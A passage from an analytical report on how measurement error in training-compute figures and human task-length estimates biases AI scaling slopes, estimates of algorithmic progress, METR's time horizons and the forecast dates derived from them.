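| Sample and recorded spread | Assumed compute error (OOM) | λ | Slope range, ignoring the constants | Slope range, if the constants absorb 30% |
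|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 0.95 OOM | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.79 to 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.92 |
| All models, 0.95 OOM | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.79 to 1.32 | 0.79 to 1.84 |
| Large models, 0.8 OOM | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.47 to 0.54 | 0.47 to 0.58 |
| Large models, 0.8 OOM | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.47 to 1.07 | 0.47 to 2.38 |
| Large models, 0.5 OOM | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.47 to 0.73 | 0.47 to 0.96 |
| Large models, 0.5 OOM | 0.6 | None | Impossible | Impossible |

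The last row is impossible because the errors alone would vary more than the recorded figures do.

A compute error of 0.6 OOM is also too large for the full sample. Among the major developers, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. That corresponds to a scatter of about 0.63 OOM, and compute errors above roughly 0.5 OOM would produce more scatter than this by themselves. A smaller error of 0.3 OOM would still account for about a quarter of the variance that Mertens and colleagues attribute to differences between individual models.

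Most of the 809 models are open, with published parameter and token counts. Only 16 rely on estimates from LifeArchitect.ai. If each of those estimates is wrong by 0.6 OOM and the rest are exact, the root-mean-square error is 0.08 OOM in the full sample, which hardly changes the slope. But if all 16 are among the 61 large models, the error there is 0.31 OOM. The 0.3 OOM rows are therefore realistic for large models and too pessimistic for the full sample.

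Mertens and colleagues' estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is especially doubtful. At 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, it is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. They conclude that scale accounts for the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, because their slope implies a gain of 2.9 in log-odds and the actual gain was 2.5. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, scale accounts for at most 2.2 of that gain. They repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute was estimated and still found that scale was the main cause of progress at the frontier, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend on this figure.

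### Algorithmic progress

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) gives DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 as examples of newer models that beat older ones with the same compute. To measure this improvement, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used data from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 to fit a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and training token becomes more effective every year. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

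Errors in compute make this kind of estimate too high, because the date coefficient absorbs part of the compute effect. Let *m* be the true rate at which better methods save compute, in OOM a year, and let *m*′ be the analyst's estimate. In a straight-line version of the regression, performance rises by β(*m* + *g*) a year. The analyst divides this by the fitted compute slope, λ₁β, where λ₁ is the partial reliability, and gets *m*′ + *g* = (*m* + *g*)/λ₁. The true rate is therefore *m* = λ₁(*m*′ + *g*) − *g*. The table applies this formula to the 8.4-month estimate, with *g* set to the growth rate that the 2024 study cites, a doubling of compute every six months.

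| Partial reliability λ₁ | Yearly gain from better methods | Time for required compute to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| 0.95 | 2.4-fold | 9.5 months |
| 0.9 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| 0.8 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| 0.7 | 1.3-fold | 30 months |

The estimate of algorithmic progress is much more sensitive than the compute slope because it is the difference between two large numbers. At a λ₁ of 0.58, the estimate would fall to zero.

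The 2024 estimate probably avoids the worst of this bias. Its models span more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the researchers took parameter and token counts mainly from published papers. If log compute has a standard deviation of 2 OOM and date explains half its variance, an error of 0.3 OOM gives a λ₁ of about 0.95, and the bias is smaller than the study's statistical uncertainty.

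Samples of recent large models are more exposed to compute errors. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared improvements in method made compute 7.5 times as effective between their first and last periods, which they calculate by dividing the period effect by the compute slope, 0.692/0.789, and raising 10 to that power. The same calculation gives a factor of 2.2 for all the major developers' models, 1.7 for the smaller half of them, and 51 for the larger half. The larger half has the flattest compute slope and the least certain compute figures, so compute errors would be expected to make its progress look fastest. Real differences between small and large models could have the same effect, and two of the period effects are statistically insignificant.

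Later estimates of progress are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold per year from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the most compute-efficient models at each date, which again favours models with underestimated compute. This bias grows with the number of models compared. With errors of 0.3 OOM, the model with the lowest compute estimate among 3 equally efficient models would appear 0.25 OOM too efficient on average, and among 30 it would appear 0.61 OOM too efficient. If the number of models grew from 3 to 30 in two years, the measured yearly rate would be about 1.5 times too high, which is far too little to explain a 16-fold rate. Part of the gap arises because the new figure includes post-training, while the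 2024 study covers only pre-training.

### When better methods go with more compute

The main objection to these bounds is that large laboratories differ from small ones in more than compute. A company that can afford a huge training run can also hire better researchers, run more experiments and buy better data. These advantages raise its models' scores too, so the estimated slope includes their effect as well as that of compute. This violates the assumption that the scatter around the line is unrelated to true compute, and no correction for errors in the compute figures solves the problem.

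Suppose ten times the compute adds 8 points, and laboratories with ten times the compute also have better methods worth another 2 points. With perfect compute data, the fitted slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the *R*² is 0.8, the bounds run from 10 to 12.5 and exclude the true effect of 8. A slope of 10 may still predict the next model's score well if compute and methods keep improving together, but not if only compute changes.

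Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises this problem for the 2024 estimate. Including the release date removes the average improvement in methods over time, but models from the same year still differ in the quality of their methods, and developers may choose how much compute to use partly based on that quality. Let *r* be the extra method quality, measured in OOM of compute, that accompanies each extra OOM of compute among models of the same date. The fitted slope is then too high by a factor of 1 + *r*, and the true rate of progress is (1 + *r*)(*m*′ + *g*) − *g*.

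The 2.7-fold yearly gain should have been 4.9-fold if *r* is 0.25, and 1.5-fold if *r* is −0.25. Measurement error biases the estimates in the opposite direction from a positive *r*, so the two can cancel. For example, if λ₁ were 0.8 and *r* were 0.25, both the compute slope and the estimate of progress would be correct.

It is unclear whether *r* is positive or negative. In Whitfill's simulations, selection made progress look up to four times too fast or too slow. Whitfill then applied some experimental results and found weak evidence that the 2024 study overstated progress ninefold, which would mean better methods went with *less* compute. This could happen if small models attract attention only when they are unusually efficient, or if they learned from larger models whose compute nobody counted. Mertens and colleagues also found that developers of larger models tended to use compute less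 efficiently, though the relationship wasn't statistically significant. The objection that the bounds miss this bias is correct, but the bias doesn't necessarily make slopes too steep.

The share of compute that a new method saves can also depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without past innovations. Most innovations saved the same share of compute at every scale, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. But the transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

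A regression with separate terms for compute and date can't represent an invention that saves more compute as training runs grow, so the analyst records the increase in savings as new algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, on a log scale, to two changes of this kind, the transformer and the switch from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's. That share relies on extrapolating from models with at most 29 million parameters. If it is roughly right, much of the progress that the 2024 study attributed to the passage of time would not have happened if compute had stopped growing.

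### Fitting within model families

An analyst can avoid much of the confounding by comparing only models that one developer trained by the same method at different sizes. This also reduces measurement error, because the developer has usually published the parameter and token counts. Any remaining error that multiplies every model's compute by the same factor leaves the slope unchanged.

In a 2025 study, Ho and colleagues regressed capability scores on compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. A tenfold increase in compute raised the score by 0.41 units in the first generation, 0.46 in the second and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. From the average of these slopes, they estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. A flatter slope means that more of the improvement is attributed to better methods, so using each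 generation's slope separately gave central estimates of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold. The full range was from no progress to 50-fold. The researchers couldn't explain the low slope for Llama 3.1.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the idea to time horizons in November 2025, using Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted 30 data points with one shared slope and a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the constants did not, and 94.9% after they adjusted compute as Owen had.

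The adjusted slope was 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8. The forum post's pooled slope of 0.694 implied a factor of 4.9, which was the post's lower bound. The post cautioned that the pooled figure mixes compute with better methods, and reported a slope of 0.509 from four GPT models alone. Improvement in methods is more than enough to explain the difference between the adjusted and pooled slopes. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year while compute grows fivefold, and the two rise in step, a true slope of 0.454 would appear as 0.81 in a regression that leaves out the date.

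The close fit is less reassuring than it looks because the 30 points come from only two families, and several share the same model and compute figure. The points also level off at the top, and a curve that flattens as compute grows explained 97.2% of the variation. The compute adjustment also widens the range between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models from 1.7 orders of magnitude to 2.1 with DeepMind's Chinchilla constants, or to 2.4 with the refitted ones, so the choice of constants alone changes the Llama slope by about a seventh.

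A within-family slope also leaves out the improvement from one generation to the next, which a forecaster has to estimate separately. Whitfill and colleagues combined their slope with the past growth of time horizons and compute to get the 3.5-fold yearly gain used above, with a 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

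## Task-length error in METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons depend on estimates of how long its tasks take humans. In March 2026, METR used SIMEX to measure how far errors in these estimates distort the horizons. The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model METR had measured, from about 12 hours to under 8.

### From success rates to a horizon

The task suite behind the March results has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a human about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits this curve to the agent's results:

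chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ).

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and *k* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*k*).

For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon *h* was 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, so the slope *k* was about 0.6. With those values, the curve still predicts a 37% chance that the model completes a 30-hour task. The suite has no tasks long enough that the model nearly always fails them, so the data barely constrain the curve for long tasks.

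METR introduced this suite in January 2026 to replace a smaller one. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before and reported that the new values mostly lay within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026).

### How METR times its tasks

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and times them. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If nobody attempted a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate. The share is much higher among long tasks. A statistician who works with METR wrote in an online discussion that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human timings.

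The averaging method also matters. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, wrote for METR that an arithmetic mean would make the average times about 25% longer. Top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired. METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs, because the people it hires lack the background knowledge of someone who does similar work in their own job.

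METR measured the random error by comparing different people's times on the same task, and found that 80% of single timings are within about a factor of 3 of the true length (a standard deviation of 0.34 orders of magnitude). It checked the guesses on tasks where a researcher had estimated the length before anyone was timed, and found that 80% are within a factor of 4 (0.46 orders of magnitude). Averaging four timings would halve the standard deviation for timings, but each guess is a single estimate, so its error can't be reduced this way. The true error in the guesses may also be larger, because METR could check them only on tasks that somebody had finished.

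### Why noise lengthens the longest horizons

Noise in the predictor made forecasts too low in the regressions of scores on compute, but here it makes the strongest models' horizons too long, because a horizon is itself a value of the predictor, task length. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated. When a model solves a 6-hour task that METR has recorded as 12 hours, it gets credit for a 12-hour task.

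Classical error multiplies the distance between the 50% point and the average task by 1/λ on a log scale, by the earlier result for S-curves. If the average task takes 30 minutes, λ is 0.9 and a model's true horizon is 8 hours (16 times the average), the measured horizon is 30 minutes × 16^(1/0.9), or about 10.9 hours.

| True 50% horizon | Measured 50% horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.5 minutes | −26% |
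| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | None |
| 8 hours | 10.9 hours | +36% |
| 24 hours | 37 hours | +54% |

The same noise makes weak models look weaker and strong models look stronger, so progress looks faster than it is. If λ stayed at 0.9, a true doubling time of 4.4 months would appear as 4 months.

The 80% horizon is closer to the average task length than the 50% horizon is, so noise stretches it less, and the flattening of the curve lowers it. If the model in the example had a true 80% horizon of 1 hour and the recorded lengths were typically off by a factor of two, the two effects would almost cancel. For a model with a shorter 80% horizon, the flattening would have the larger effect, and the measured value would be too low.

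A mistake in METR's own code had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### What METR's SIMEX correction found

METR applied SIMEX, which adds noise and extrapolates back to none, to the horizons as follows:

1. It assumed lognormal errors with a standard deviation of 1.05 (on the natural log scale) for guessed lengths and 0.78/√*n* for tasks with *n* successful timings. It treated the shortest tasks as exact, because it had timed them differently and they hardly affect the result.
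2. For each level of added noise, it created 200 altered datasets and refitted the success curve to each.
3. It fitted an exponential curve to the ratio between the altered horizons and the original one, and extended the curve back to the point that stands for no error.

The exponential form is reasonable because, under the S-curve formula, the log of the 50% horizon rises linearly with the variance of the noise.

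For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. If the average task takes 30 minutes, the 36% fall corresponds to a λ of about 0.86, so the invented example is fairly close to the real case.

The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5, which were closer to the middle of the suite. This fits with Kwa's report in January that adding independent noise to the human times had hardly changed METR's results, though the models in the original paper were much weaker.

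The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon rose by more than half on average, but the increase in individual datasets ranged from 0% to 150%. Overall, METR judges that noise could be inflating frontier models' 50% horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, though it can't rule out a cut of anywhere from 0% to 60%. For 80% horizons, it suggests an increase of perhaps 20%, with a range from 0% to 50%.

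METR also assumed that all of the error is classical, which may make the correction too large. A researcher with little information about a task might guess the typical length for tasks of its kind. The error in that guess would be Berkson error, which doesn't move the 50% point, so there would be less inflation to remove.

As a simpler check, METR capped every recorded length at 8 hours, reasoning that several tasks really do take at least that long. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours. METR concluded that gross overestimates of the longest tasks don't explain the results. But the cap wouldn't correct other errors, such as a recorded length of 6 hours for a task that really takes 2.

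### Other curves and private tasks

Very easy tasks cause part of the trouble with the 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on them, but AI agents occasionally fail one. Each such failure is so improbable under a steep curve that a flatter curve fits the data better, and this raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

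METR therefore tried several other curves. One multiplies the predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that even a trivial task carries some risk of failure. Another uses the same steepness for every model. A third, the Weibull curve, comes from the study of survival times. METR also repeated the analysis on private tasks alone, because 34 of the 228 tasks have public solutions that a model could have seen in training. The table shows the horizons for Opus 4.6 after the SIMEX correction, with the change it made in brackets.

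| Success curve | 50% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks | 80% horizon, all tasks | 80% horizon, private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7h 38m (−36%) | 5h 20m (−26%) | 1h 16m (+9%) | 1h 1m (+19%) |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 7h 4m (−37%) | 5h 9m (−26%) | 1h 25m (+11%) | 1h 11m (+22%) |
| Logistic with shared steepness | 7h 51m (−6%) | 5h 36m (−3%) | 1h 30m (−6%) | 1h 3m (−3%) |
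| Weibull | 6h 49m (−39%) | 5h 13m (−30%) | 1h 14m (+9%) | 1h 7m (+20%) |

Before the correction, estimates of the 50% horizon on all tasks ranged from about 8.4 to 12 hours across the four curves. After it, they differ by no more than about an hour. The curve with shared steepness changed least and best predicted results on held-out task families. This is some evidence that the original 12-hour estimate was too high, whatever the exact size of the noise.

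METR also tried a curve with no fixed shape, which follows the local average success rate. With added noise, the curve sometimes didn't cross 50%, so SIMEX couldn't produce a corrected 50% horizon.

Dropping the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's uncorrected 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The larger drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a handful of public machine-learning research tasks, including one that it always completed and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is especially good at this kind of optimisation problem. If so, the private-only figures are no more accurate than the others, but they show how much a few tasks can change a horizon estimate.

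METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval reflects the limited sample of tasks but not the errors in their lengths. Most of the corrected values are inside it, although those for private tasks are at its lower edge. Cotra also notes that the suite had only 19 tasks with estimated lengths above 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and 4 reliably.

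### Errors that more timings would not average out

SIMEX deals with random errors, but the human times could also be consistently too long or too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines several ways this could happen and carries the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and the doubling time.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, which is consistent with METR's view that the choice of tasks matters more. But if every recorded task length were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would stay the same, because all the horizons would be multiplied by the same factor.

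METR estimates task lengths from successful human attempts only, but if someone gives up on a task after five hours, the task probably takes that person more than five hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would undo much of the SIMEX correction. Raising the corrected 7 hours 38 minutes by those percentages gives 9.8 to 11.2 hours, although the two adjustments come from separate analyses and may not combine so simply. METR left failures out on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. If so, the true adjustment is smaller.

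ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and asked METR for it. If stronger people did attempt them, the recorded lengths of hard tasks are too short relative to those of easy tasks, and the measured trend would be too slow.

An error that grows with task length would affect recent progress more than the long-run trend. Suppose recorded lengths are correct up to 2 hours but double the true length by 12 hours. A model series whose measured horizon rose from 2 to 12 hours would have actually risen from 2 to 6, and the true doubling time over that period would be about 1.6 times the measured one. Over the suite's full range, roughly 10,000-fold, the same twofold error would change the doubling time by only 8%. Kwa relied on that wide range to defend the long-run trend, but also reported an objection from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most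 long tasks have no timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### The dispute over the 80% horizon

Two tasks that take a human the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This makes an 80% success rate on two-hour tasks hard to interpret.

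In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) distinguishes two definitions of a model's 80% time horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly drawn task of that length. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task of average difficulty, but a 97% chance on the easier half of one-hour tasks and a 35% chance on the harder half. Its average success rate on one-hour tasks is 66%, so its marginal horizon must be shorter than an hour. At 50% the two definitions agree, because the easier and harder tasks balance out.

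Moss fitted a model in which each task has its own difficulty, and the average difficulty depends on how long the task takes humans. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty for their length (the typical horizon) and 0.8 minutes when the model accounted for the spread in difficulty (the marginal horizon). METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR was in effect computing the typical horizon, and that its figures were therefore about ten times too high for predicting how a model will do on a random task.

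Researchers who work with METR replied that its method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to results on all tasks of a given length, easy and hard, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve flatter. Moss accepted that "typical" was the wrong description, but doubted that METR's figure was truly marginal either, because METR doesn't explicitly average over the range of difficulties.

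It was still unclear why the marginal figures differed so much. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal one. The statistician mentioned above had built a similar Bayesian model and also used the marginal definition, but got 80% horizons for recent leading models that were about twice METR's.

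The statistician attributed the gap to measurement error. Moss's model treats human times as exact, so an error in a recorded time looks like a difference in difficulty. If METR records a six-hour task as one hour, the model treats it as an extraordinarily hard one-hour task. Guessed lengths further widen the apparent spread in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. The statistician had handled timed and guessed tasks separately and defined the horizon using only timed tasks. Moss agreed that this could account for the gap, and had already warned that ignoring errors in human times might affect the horizons.

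Whether the horizon should include error in task-length estimates depends on how it will be used, just as the flat regression line suited only some forecasts. A manager who can only roughly guess how long a job will take should include the error in that guess, which favours a shorter 80% horizon. Someone asking about tasks that truly take an hour should leave it out. METR's published figure isn't designed for either purpose, and its curve has too few parameters to estimate the 80% point independently. Kwa notes that improvement on tasks a model solves only 20% of the time can even lower its 80% horizon, because the curve becomes flatter.

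### Whether longer always means harder

The correction for noise assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the log of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost linearly elsewhere. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

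Timing errors of equal size would flatten the relationship at every length, so they don't readily explain one flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian take the human times as given and don't test for such errors.

They fitted both their curves and METR's to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Their curves did better on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the two sets of curves were almost the same, so using the new curves changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest values.

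They also estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's published numbers may therefore be a good measure of general ability at software tasks even where they are a poor measure of task length.

### The November 2026 update

Opus 4.6 is no longer close to the frontier, and the suite METR used to measure it no longer has tasks hard enough for the newest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

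METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week. The time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

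The 36% correction for Opus 4.6 doesn't necessarily apply to these models. Adding long tasks raises the average length in the suite, which brings the strongest models closer to the middle of the data and reduces the inflation. But long tasks are expensive to time, so a larger share of the lengths may be guesses, which would lower λ. The table shows the true horizon of a model with a measured horizon of 40 hours, using illustrative values for λ and the average task length.

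| Average task length | True horizon if λ = 0.9 | True horizon if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 26 hours | 17 hours |
| 2 hours | 30 hours | 22 hours |
| 8 hours | 34 hours | 29 hours |

The relationship between task length and difficulty could also change. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly straight line for longer tasks, but they see no reason why it should continue past 30 hours. If difficulty levels off over some range, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, the measured horizon could jump without much change in ability.

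In the update, METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The working-week figure therefore describes tasks whose answers a program can check, and even a perfectly measured horizon on those tasks wouldn't apply to all work of the same length.

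It isn't clear how to define the human time for very long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that a project lasting several months is often a collection of shorter tasks that different people could do at once. A colleague has proposed measuring such work by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would take. The two measures could give very different lengths for the same project, and collecting more timings wouldn't settle which one to use.

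## How far forecast dates move

A forecaster turns a fitted trend into a date by dividing the distance to a threshold by the speed at which models approach it. Measurement error can distort either number. In the simplest cases, noise in compute figures makes the date too late, while noise in METR's task lengths makes it too early.

### From compute to a date

Suppose a regression of scores on estimated compute predicts a threshold score at 4 OOM above the sample's mean compute. If the errors are classical and λ is 0.8, the true line reaches that score at 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 OOM above the mean. Frontier compute growing 4.8-fold a year (0.68 OOM) takes 4.7 years to rise 3.2 OOM and 5.9 years to rise 4 OOM, so the uncorrected forecast is 1.2 years too late.

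For a straight line, the delay is (1 − λ)*d*/*g* years, where *d* is the uncorrected distance from the mean in OOM. The delay doesn't depend on the largest model's compute. If that model's true compute is 1 OOM above the mean, both dates are 1.5 years closer but still 1.2 years apart.

| λ | Years too late if *d* = 2 OOM | Years too late if *d* = 4 OOM | Years too late if *d* = 6 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
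| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.64 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

The growth rate matters at least as much. If we allow for drift in the compute figures, growth could be between 0.55 and 0.83 OOM a year, so the corrected 3.2 OOM could take from 3.9 to 5.8 years.

The direction of the error can change if the regression also includes release date. In the earlier example, scores truly rose by 10 points per OOM of compute and 3 points a year, but noise in compute changed these estimates to about 8.1 and 4. If compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year, the true and estimated rates both give five years for a 40-point gain. If compute growth slows, the noise makes the forecast too early. The forecast is 6.7 years instead of 7.3 if growth halves, and 10.1 years instead of 13.3 if it stops.

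### From time horizons to a date

METR's correction for noisy task lengths cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%. That is 0.64 of a doubling (log₂(1/0.64) ≈ 0.64), or 2.8 months of progress if horizons double every 4.3 months. If every model's horizon were overstated by the same share, every forecast date would move 2.8 months later.

However, the correction hardly changed models released before Claude Opus 4.5, so it also flattens the trend. Take a line through two models released two years apart, and correct only the later one:

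1. Before the correction, the horizon doubles 24/4.3 = 5.58 times in two years.
2. After it, the horizon doubles 5.58 − 0.64 = 4.94 times, or once every 4.9 months.
3. A target ten doublings above the later model's measured horizon was 43 months away. It is now 10.64 doublings away at the slower rate, which takes 51.7 months.

The forecast slips by nearly nine months, about three from the lower starting point and the rest from the slower growth.

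Real models give a similar result. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 about 35 months later. Between those releases, the horizon doubled every 4.7 months if Opus 4.6's was 12 hours, or every 5.1 months with the corrected figure. A trend line fitted to more models moves less. If it is fitted to five models spaced six months apart and only the last model's horizon is corrected, the forecast date for the ten-doubling target moves about six months later.

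METR could not rule out any cut from 0% to 60%. In the two-point example, a cut in that range delays the target by 0 to 21 months.

Sampling error shifts forecast dates about as much as the central correction does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. At that rate, ten doublings take 43 months, with a range of 35 to 53. The choice of period shifts the date more. The doubling time over 2019 to 2025 was 196 days, at which ten doublings take 64 months, 21 months longer than at the recent rate.

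### Why the errors point in opposite directions

In both calculations, noise multiplies distances from the average by 1/λ. With compute, it stretches the distance from the sample mean to the threshold. Models still have to cover most of that distance, so the threshold looks further away than it is. With time horizons, noise stretches the distance between the average task length and the horizons the strongest models have already reached, so those models look closer to the threshold than they are.

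Both errors affect a regression of log horizon on log compute. If λ is 0.8 for the compute figures and noise in task lengths stretches the log horizons by a factor of 1/0.9, the fitted slope is 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of the true one. The two errors partly cancel, but a forecaster can't assume this without estimating both.

### Four curves through the same data

These shifts are calculated assuming a straight trend on a log scale. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four types of trend to METR's data. The linear trend doubles the horizon at a steady rate, the quadratic one accelerates, the power law can do either, and the saturating one levels off. All four were almost equally good at predicting results left out of the fit, but they give very different dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years.

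| Trend | One-month horizon, mean (95% interval) | 125-year horizon, mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

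Using the quadratic trend instead of the linear one brings the forecast date for a one-month horizon forward by 10 months and the date for a 125-year horizon forward by 31 months. For comparison, the two-point calculation above delays the 125-year date by about 11 months, assuming a 2,000-hour working year and a 12-hour starting horizon.

Moss acknowledges that the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. The forecast date also depends on whether success means an 80% chance of completing a randomly drawn task or one of typical difficulty. The linear trend reaches 125 years in August 2034 under the first definition, 20 months later than under the second, although Moss summarizes the effect on timelines as no more than about a year.

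A METR researcher objected that Moss had left out the older models. The researcher expected only the linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period well. Moss refitted all four curves with the older models included and still couldn't tell which fit best. None of the smooth curves followed a visible kink in the data well.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. It fitted an S-curve to the horizons rather than their logarithms, so the few longest horizons dominate the fit. Errors in task lengths distort those horizons most. The plateau has not appeared so far, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update.

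### If compute growth slows

Slower compute growth could delay forecast dates by years. In the projection by Whitfill and colleagues mentioned earlier, a slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth from about 2028 moves the date when AI can complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would come after the slowdown.

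Their model assumes that better methods come from experiments and that compute limits the number of experiments. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer discoveries. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the log horizon. If human researchers also contribute, that growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

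The model excludes a feedback loop in which AI researchers speed up progress without more compute. Such a loop would bring the dates forward. But results within model families weakly suggest that the benefit of extra compute shrinks as models grow. Including that pattern raises the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

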